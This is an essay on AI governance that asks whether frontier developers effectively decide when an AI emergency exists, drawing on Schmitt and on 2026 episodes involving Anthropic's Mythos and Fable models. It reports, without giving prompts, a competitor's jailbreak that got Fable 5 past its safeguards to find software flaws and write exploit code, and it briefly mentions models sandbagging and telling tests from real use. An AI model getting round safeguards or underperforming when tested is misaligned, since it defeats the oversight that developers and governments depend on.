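# Private monopoly on the knowledge of whether an AI emergency exists

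## What it means for an AI company to decide whether an emergency exists

The few companies that train the most capable AI models also run most of the tests that would show whether one of those models has become dangerous, and they keep the logs of what the models do. One argument in AI governance is that these companies, rather than any government, therefore decide in practice whether an AI emergency exists. An AI emergency is a danger from an AI model grave and urgent enough to call for measures outside ordinary law or policy. Governments have wide powers to deal with such a danger, but they cannot use them until they learn of it.

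A developer is a company that trains frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Because that level rises, a model that counts as a frontier model one year may not the next. Capability evidence is anything that shows what a model can do or has done, such as test results, logs, incidents and research findings. Some of it comes from internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without releasing it. If a developer's programmers have an unreleased model work on the company's code, the record of what the model did is on the company's servers, and people outside the company may not know that the model exists.

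Developers also fit their models with safeguards (training, filters and access rules) meant to stop people from using a model for harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round these safeguards. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do without them, so judging its seriousness requires evidence about the model's capabilities. Governments can get some evidence of their own through pre-deployment testing, in which a government body or another outsider examines a model before the developer releases it. The government bodies for this are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in the US and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain.

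### Declaring an emergency and acting on it

The political theory behind the argument comes from Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a German constitutional lawyer who published *Political Theology* in 1922, under the Weimar Republic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* entry, he sided with the Nazis after 1933, defended Hitler's extra-judicial killings of political opponents and helped to purge German jurisprudence of Jewish influence. Scholars still argue over whether his Weimar writings foreshadowed this. Many who reject his politics still think his account of emergency power needs an answer.

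In the *Introduction* to his English translation of the book, Schwab presents Schmitt as a twentieth-century Hobbes who thought that people are basically dangerous and that their main goal is physical security. On this view, subjects owe the sovereign obedience for as long as the sovereign can protect them. The book's first chapter opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." The exception is a situation in which a state suspends its normal legal order to meet an extreme emergency.

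Schmitt argues that no rule can fully settle whether a real emergency has arrived. Laws are general rules that fit normal conditions, and nobody can list in advance what an extreme emergency will look like or what it will take to end it. Someone therefore has to decide, and a constitution can at most name the person who may act. If no court or parliament can check that person, Schmitt thinks that person is the sovereign, who decides "whether there is an extreme emergency as well as what must be done".

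That last phrase covers two decisions, and Schmitt gives both to the same person. The first is declaring, or judging that an emergency exists, and the second is acting, or choosing the measures. The two can be separated, and a long liberal tradition holds that they should be.

The Roman Republic is the usual example of letting one body declare an emergency and another wield the emergency powers. The Senate would call for a dictator, and a consul would name one. The dictator had broad powers for six months at most, but he could not create his own office by announcing a crisis. In their typology of emergency powers, *The Law of the Exception*, Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) treat this separation as the important feature of the Roman model. It matters because anyone who gains power from an emergency has a motive to find one, and to keep finding one after it has passed. Under Article 48 of the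 Weimar constitution, by contrast, the president could both judge that public order was in danger and take the measures, though parliament could revoke them.

By Schmitt's standard, the Roman dictator was not sovereign, because he held delegated power for a limited time to defend an existing constitution. Schmitt's answer to liberals is that the law can say who decides but can never guide the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a fair rejoinder, that the law already does a lot by saying who decides. A legal system can give someone the authority to make even a final and possibly mistaken decision without having a sovereign in the old sense. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* warns that admirers of the Roman case cite it far more often than they understand it. It also disputes the idea that an emergency switches a state from normal law to no law. Institutions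 and laws continue to constrain the people in charge even under extreme emergency powers, so no state is ever wholly subject to one person's will.

Neither side in this dispute needed to worry much about how people learn of an emergency. A Roman senator could hear of an approaching army from refugees, traders or the next town. The argument about AI companies starts from a case where the news would probably come only from the company, which has its own interests in the matter.

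### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The evidence that a frontier model has become dangerous arises mostly inside the developer.
2. States cannot observe that evidence directly.
3. States use emergency powers only when they believe there is cause.
4. So whoever controls the evidence controls the occasion for using those powers.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the support for the opening premise. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which synthesizes research published before December 2025. It treats information asymmetry as one of four kinds of obstacle facing policymakers. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how a model performed on internal evaluations, but they disclose only part of this. Some of the secrecy has legitimate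 reasons, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping the model secure, though it leaves regulators just as uninformed.

Outsiders cannot easily rebuild the missing evidence themselves either. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would push the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. In most sciences a rival laboratory can repeat a doubtful experiment, but almost nobody except another AI developer could pay to train a leading model again. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, so outside researchers may have no access to the models most likely to pose unexpected dangers.

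However, the report claims only that "policymakers sometimes lack certain kinds of data and evidence", which is much weaker than claiming that companies have a monopoly. Once a developer releases a model, anyone can probe it, and if the developer publishes the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), researchers can examine its inner workings for as long as they like. People harmed by an attacker using a model also have their own evidence. The premise of a monopoly is strongest for internal deployment and the weeks before a release, and it weakens as a model spreads.

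A company can also hold evidence without knowing what it means. Bengio and colleagues say that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a model. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. A company may have the decisive log on its servers without any employee having read it. OpenAI came close to this position in July 2026, when it held evidence of a breach that it had not recognised. In such a case the company controls the evidence without deciding anything, and the result for the state is just as bad.

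The premise that states cannot observe the evidence directly is true mainly because of present arrangements. A state has police, courts and spies, and it could send inspectors into a developer's offices if its legislature decided to. At present, states mostly ask companies for information. The 2026 report notes that China, the European Union and the United States have called for measures such as safety evaluations, transparency disclosures, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and have begun to put them in place. It adds that these frameworks are too recent for their usefulness to be known. Several of them depend on the company noticing something and reporting it accurately to an official. It would be more accurate to say that states do not observe the evidence directly unless the company cooperates or the law compels it to, and most proposed remedies try to change those conditions.

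The claim that states need cause to declare an emergency is the weakest part of the argument. Governments have declared emergencies on thin grounds and kept them in force on even thinner ones. *The Captured Exception*, a 2026 essay on the US government's treatment of AI companies, cites a Congressional Research Service count of emergencies declared under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. By autumn 2025, presidents had declared 77, and 46 were still in force. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, over the hostages in Tehran. It was renewed for the forty-sixth time in November 2025, on grounds other than new evidence about the hostage-taking.

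A developer's private evidence determines whether officials act only if it would move their estimate of the risk across the threshold for action. Suppose officials think a model will cause a disaster costing *L* with probability *p*, and that emergency measures costing *C* would prevent it. Acting makes sense for them when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is above *C*/*L*. If the measures cost a tenth as much as the disaster, the threshold is 10 percent. Officials who start at 2 percent will do nothing. If the developer has a test result that would move them to 40 percent, its choice to share the result determines whether they act. If the result would move them only to 5 percent, they would not act even if they saw it. Officials who start at 15 percent would act whether or not the developer shared the 40 percent result.

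So a company that controls the evidence can control whether the government recognizes an emergency, but only when officials are calm and the truth would alarm them. This claim is narrower than the argument's conclusion, but it covers the cases that people worry about most, because a sudden jump in what a model can do is likely to come when officials are calm.

### What survives of the argument

Even a developer with perfect evidence would not be making Schmitt's decision. Schmitt held that nobody can define the exception factually in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that the power to decide on the exception amounts to the power to decide what should count as one. A test might show that a model can break into a bank's network without help, but not whether this calls for emergency powers or only a warning to the bank. Officials who know everything the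 company knows might conclude that ordinary law is enough. They might also ignore excellent evidence because an election is coming or because they distrust its source.

A Schmittian sovereign also needs the actual power to suspend the law and impose order, with enough public support to sustain it. No AI company can suspend a statute. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to two of its models, the company switched them off for everyone because it had no practical way to sort its users by nationality. *The Captured Exception* takes that order as proof that the state is the sovereign, since whoever commands the exception is the one who rules. It argues that Washington declined to write general rules for AI so that it would stay free to command individual firms.

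As an account of acting, this seems right. As an account of declaring it leaves something out, because a government does not write such a letter on a Friday evening for no reason. The report that prompted this one came from another company, a competitor of Anthropic. The state held all the power to act, and the occasion still came to it from the industry. (It did not come from the firm that made the models, which suggests that where a monopoly exists it may belong to a small group of companies that can tell on each other.)

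The essay borrows an example from John Locke, who defended the executive's power to act without legal authority by imagining officials who pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading through a city. Officials who hear of the fire early may need to pull down only one house. If they hear an hour later, they may need to pull down a street, and later still, pulling down buildings may not help. Timing also matters with AI, because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A government that learns of the danger a day before publication may still be able to stop the release, an option it will not have afterward. Deciding whether an emergency exists is separable from deciding how to respond, but the first decision affects the second, because a company that discloses the danger late can leave the state with fewer measures to choose from,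 even though it has no say over which one the state chooses.

The company therefore keeps control over timing and occasion, while legal sovereignty stays with the state. This control has no legal force and may seem modest next to the power Schmitt describes, but it affects the bargain that Schwab finds in Schmitt, in which subjects obey and the sovereign protects them. A state that learns of a class of dangers only when a company chooses to mention them needs that company's help to protect its subjects from them.

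Deciding whether an emergency exists is a different power from refusing a government demand. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, examines Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Fried asks whether a private corporation should have "a de facto veto over state action". In a dispute of that kind, the government knows what the company has refused, and the two end up in court. Fried can reconstruct the dispute from the contracts, designations and rulings it produced. When a company stays silent about a dangerous test result, there is no such record, because the government doesn't know there is anything to ask for.

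### Four powers a developer may hold

A company can control the evidence in several ways, and a rule that prevents one may still allow the others.

A developer can decide whether to test its models for dangerous capabilities. A capability that nobody looks for produces no evidence, at least until someone uses it. Testing takes time, and Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. Some tests are also unpleasant to run, because checking whether a model can help with weapons may mean prompting it to do parts of the work. Outsiders will struggle to police this choice, because a company that has not looked can truthfully report that it has found nothing, and an official who reads the report may not be able to tell how hard the company looked.

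The developer comes closest to doing what Schmitt described when it interprets the results, because test results on AI models rarely settle whether an emergency exists. Performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict what a model will do in the world. In 2025 several developers ran tests and could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, which may well have been the sensible choice. But the same results were also consistent with holding the models back or calling the health ministry, and the companies chose among these options.

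In 2025, twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they will manage such risks. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set thresholds, and what happens when a model crosses one. One company could therefore treat a result as serious while another treats the same result as minor, even though the danger to everyone else is the same.

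The developer also chooses whom to tell, and when. It might privately tell its own government, the firms whose software is at risk, the public, or nobody. Reporting laws try to change the incentives that might lead a company to tell nobody. Officials who hear a week before the public have time to prepare a response instead of improvising one when the news breaks. Most governments are unlikely to be told first, because few notable models are made in their countries. The *International AI Safety Report* reproduces figures showing that US developers produced 64.5 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2 percent, which leaves about one in nine for all other countries combined. A government in Nairobi or Madrid will usually have to learn about a dangerous model from a foreign company, perhaps through a foreign government, and either may have reasons to wait.

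Finally, a developer can raise a false alarm. A state that cannot see inside the company has trouble refuting a claimed emergency, just as it has trouble discovering a real one. A company might exaggerate what its model can do because danger makes good advertising, or because it expects the resulting rules to burden smaller firms more. It might denounce a rival's model as dangerous. It might also be wrong, because the tests are unreliable. The 2026 report warns that governments that act too early can entrench interventions that do not work. After a few false alarms, officials would also learn to discount later warnings, including true ones.

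This power seems easier to keep in check than the other three. When a company raises an alarm, officials can demand the evidence for it, but when a company stays silent, they have no claim to question. To check the evidence, a government needs access to the model and its own staff who can rerun the tests, and in an urgent case it needs both within days.

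## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: governments learn of a danger from the company that made it

Claude Mythos Preview is a frontier model from Anthropic, a San Francisco company. It can find flaws in software and write exploits, the code that uses those flaws to break in. It does both so well that Anthropic chose not to offer it to the public when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. Governments learned what the model could do mostly from Anthropic. The company was unusually cooperative in coming forward when no law required it to, but most officials still relied on its word for weeks.

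### Six weeks inside the company

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, gives the earliest dates. During training, the model showed signs of very strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, its first such review, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

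According to a Bloomberg account quoted in NextDraft's *Up in Arms*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini tried Claude Mythos Preview on his laptop between events at a wedding in Bali and within hours found numerous ways into systems used around the world. Back in San Francisco, he discovered that the model could build break-in tools by itself, including tools against Linux, which runs most of the world's servers.

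Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In March, when its staff were already using Mythos Preview, Anthropic had written publicly that its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, which had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times on the same task.

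It is harder to say when officials heard. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* said that the company briefed senior US officials "prior to any external release", but gave no date. By 7 April many of Anthropic's partner firms had been using the model for several weeks. If their access counts as an external release, the briefings began in March. On 29 March, three days after an accidental leak exposed the model's existence, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning officials about large-scale cyberattacks, according to NCT, a small news site. Officials may therefore have gone without the news for up to five weeks, and the public for six, apart from what the leak revealed.

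Senior officials were worried before the announcement. About a week earlier, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call about AI and cyberattacks with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and two security firms. According to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, Vance had grown more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the big banks to the Treasury on 7 April, the day of the announcement, to make sure they knew of the risk.

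### Who could use the model

Anthropic gave the model to more than 50 organisations of its own choosing, under a programme it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026). They were eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and "over 40 additional organizations" that maintain important software. News reports often understate the total as about 40. The list included few of the firms that secure water systems, power grids and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

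The obvious American body to help those firms is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend everything from banks to power plants. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA was not on the list either. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, but CISA could not run it. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the agency got full access about two months after the announcement, and that the White House still had not set clear parameters for using the model. Anthropic was already releasing the successor model by then.

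Government bodies differed a good deal in what they had:

| Body | Access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Tested it before release, and a stronger version by 13 May |
| National Security Agency (US) | Using it by 21 April, according to Axios |
| CAISI (US) | Reportedly testing it by 21 April |
| Federal Office for Information Security (Germany) | Examining it in the week of the announcement, according to heise online |
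| Treasury (US) | Seeking access on 14 April, still negotiating a week later |
| CISA (US) | Briefed by 14 April, full access in June |

The Treasury's position was odd. Bessent was warning bankers about a model that his own department could not use, and that JPMorganChase already could.

Anthropic does not deserve all the blame for this. The Trump administration had cut CISA's budget, and the agency had lost more than a third of its workforce. The administration was also in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, and several people Axios approached about the model would not discuss it because of the lawsuit. Nobody has established whether Anthropic left CISA out or whether CISA was too disorganised to ask. The White House also had some say over the list, since it reportedly stalled a wider rollout later, partly because computing power was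 short.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported on 23 April that a group of users had gained access to the model without permission by guessing its online location. They gained access about six weeks before CISA did.

Governments further from the company had less information. The European Union's AI Act already obliged Anthropic to document its models' capabilities and reduce systemic risks, but Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that enforcement of those duties would begin only in August 2026. In April, the EU could not yet use the Act to compel Anthropic to disclose more than it had published. California's state cybersecurity centre was also working from the company's public statements, even though Anthropic is based in the state. Its bulletin of 28 April, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), passes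 on what "Anthropic indicates" and gets the release date wrong by a week.

### What officials could check

On the day of the announcement, an official with a good technical staff could confirm a few of the findings. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and a chain of flaws in Linux that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The maintainers had patched these flaws, so Anthropic could publish the details for anyone to examine.

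Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99 percent of which had no patch yet. Publishing the unpatched flaws would have revealed them to attackers. Carlini and colleagues admit that withholding them makes some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hashes of the withheld documents. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash, and any change to the document produces a different hash. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had the document in April.

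This lets the company prove that it isn't making things up after the fact, but an official in April could not tell from a string of characters whether the flaw was serious or whose computers had it. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline is 20 August, eleven weeks after President Trump signed an order in response. The evidence on the severity of the thousands of flaws came from a sample. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them.

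The independent evidence came from Britain's AISI, which published the first government results within five weeks of the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

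AISI's first tests seemed to support Anthropic's claims, but they used an early version of the model. On 13 May AISI reported that a newer version had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second network that the early version had failed to complete. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this stronger version as the one Anthropic had given its partners on 7 April. So for about five weeks, the best published government evidence described a weaker model than the one the banks and software firms were using. AISI was not at fault, because it could test only what the company sent.

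Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considered whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger and concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. It found a large advance in writing exploits and a less certain one in finding flaws.

### From the announcement to the order of 2 June

Until April the Trump administration had mostly tried to reduce regulation of AI companies. Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) relays that within a month of the announcement it was considering a government review of new models. White House officials had already described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models which might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released only once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Federal News Network's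 *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) links the remark to the response to Anthropic's disclosure. This would have been a very large change, since drug companies must satisfy the regulator before they can sell a drug.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but he called off the signing hours before the ceremony, while some invited executives were still on their way to Washington. A source told Axios that the president "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Kahn (2026) credits lobbying by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Trump himself said there were aspects he didn't like, and Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reports a worry about losing ground to China. The order he signed on 2 June set up a voluntary scheme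 for sharing models with the government before release.

Anthropic's announcement clearly determined when the government's response began. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, developers rather than the federal government are shaping the policy debate "at the highest levels". Officials had been calm although the truth was alarming, and Anthropic decided when they would hear it. If Anthropic had waited until May, the urgent meeting with the banks would probably have happened later too.

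Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) say in *The Next Mythos Moments* that officials acted after warnings from major companies with early access to the model. These companies gave officials a second source besides Anthropic, though Anthropic had chosen them. Anthropic had no such control over the government's response. The president, his advisers and rival technology firms argued over it, which led to the drug-style proposal, the abandoned signing and the milder order.

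Governments could also have started earlier, using their own evidence. In February AISI estimated internally that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, as its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later disclosed. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. A government that took this seriously would have expected something like Mythos Preview fairly soon. But it could not have learned from the trend that the model already existed, or that the model would beat the trend by a wide margin.

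### How long the lead lasted

The best objection to calling any of this a monopoly is that it ended so quickly. Anthropic said in April that such abilities would soon spread. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump the same month, and it finished AISI's simulated corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the early Mythos Preview. Even if Anthropic had said nothing, AISI would have known by 13 May that a model could do this, eleven weeks after Anthropic's staff began using their own model.

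Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, frontier models would have reached that level in about November. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. These figures mostly measure the ability to write exploits. Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws may have been much smaller, since the security startup AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased.

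Models that anyone can download also tend to catch up within months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap to the best closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this gap does not predict when such models will match Mythos Preview. But in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. TechInformed reported that the model had completed a simulated network attack in British and American government tests, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

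So Anthropic alone had the knowledge for some weeks, and it led in the ability itself for some months. I don't think this makes the problem small. GPT-5.5 came from another developer, so for those first months a government's second source was also a company. The harm from a few weeks' silence also depends on how long the defence takes. Software firms can patch quickly, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that a few weeks' head start may have been all that defenders needed against Mythos. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer, so if the next surprise is a model that helps to design pathogens, officials will need to hear as early as possible. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that, after the government's ban on Anthropic's newer models in June, executives who find such a capability "might think twice" about telling them.

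## The June 2026 order against Anthropic: a government acts on a competitor's report

Amazon made the report that led to the June ban on Anthropic's newer models. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models, but it also builds competing models. Two days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Amazon's chief executive told the government that his researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The next day the government issued an order that took both models offline worldwide.

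### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, a successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The government knew the release was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says Anthropic told officials the release date several times and they did not object.

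Accounts differ on how Amazon's finding reached Washington. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, cite a person who says Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and the next morning.

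On Friday senior officials met, and at about 1 p.m. the government told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat". An Anthropic source says nobody explained what the threat was. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to let any foreign person use either model, including foreigners in the US and its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

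Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter saying that talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter let the company restore Mythos 5 to listed organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

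### A private letter

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive goods and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it can tell a single company by private letter that an export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

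The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The letter cites a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Lutnick feared that such services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain in the letter why he thought this likely, and Bloomberg (2026) noted that he gave no basis for considering the restrictions necessary.

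It is also unclear whether the law allowed the order. When someone abroad uses Fable 5, they exchange text with a server, but the model stays on that server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would hardly have been necessary if the Commerce Department already had the power. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) still finds the authority plausible, though more so for the model's weights than for ordinary use. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later.

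### What Amazon had found

Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, who still advises the president, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

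Anthropic's own tests suggest a much smaller problem. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model the company tried could write the same exploit code, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as not cutting-edge. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

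Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but its comparison included other companies' models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it. The comparison shows that the demonstration itself gave attackers almost nothing new, but it doesn't show how far the technique could go. To learn whether the technique also unlocked abilities that only the strongest models have, testers would have to try it on many harder tasks. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities, and that it only got Fable 5 to answer requests within a safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the model refuses as a precaution.

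A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". An agency can confirm in a day that a bypass works, but it needs longer to determine its scope.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on the calls. Sacks says the administration asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company received no details and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may be honest, because Amodei spent the calls explaining why the bypass was not serious, and an official who had asked him to remove the model could easily have heard that as a refusal. After the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests.

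According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was paraphrasing a government body it had just been negotiating with, so the claim calls for some caution. CAISI may also have reached its view only after the order. But if the paraphrase is accurate, the Commerce Department's testers thought well of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate.

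### A government decision on company evidence

The order is strong evidence against the claim that developers decide whether an emergency exists. Anthropic said there was none, but the government overruled it in an afternoon after a phone call from a competitor. Any monopoly developers have on this knowledge is weak if a competitor can break it that easily.

Even so, most of what officials knew had come from companies. They already had Anthropic's April warning about models of this kind, and Amazon then told them that someone could bypass the safeguards that were supposed to make general release acceptable. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thinks Anthropic made the government's case for it by describing its own product as a munition.

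Amazon held a stake of at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the government overreacted, which gave its warning some credibility. Officials could be less sure of the motives of the other companies that called, which press reports do not name.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, rejects this account. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

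The government was also worried about who was using Mythos, and Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to that worry. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of trusted users, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A government can judge a foreign firm's links to Beijing better than Anthropic can, so here it was using its own knowledge. But according to the Post, Anthropic itself told officials that the list had grown.

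This history helps explain why such a modest finding had so large an effect. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier. Officials that close to acting needed only a little more evidence, and they might have acted on the published evidence alone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 disclosed that AISI had developed a jailbreak within hours.

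Officials could not quickly tell how serious Amazon's finding was. The obvious check was to give other models the same task, and Anthropic had done a version of this by Friday evening. Six days later, members of Congress were still asking the Commerce Department whether it had done the same.

### Is the state a better judge?

The people whose bank or hospital an attacker might shut down have no vote at Anthropic. In June the company was preparing to list its shares after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, which gave it a strong reason to judge a bypass to be minor. Officials have reasons to distort the truth too, but voters can replace the politicians those officials work for. The government may also know things about foreign attackers that no company knows.

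Officials also have to answer questions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, asks for the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would make that decision.

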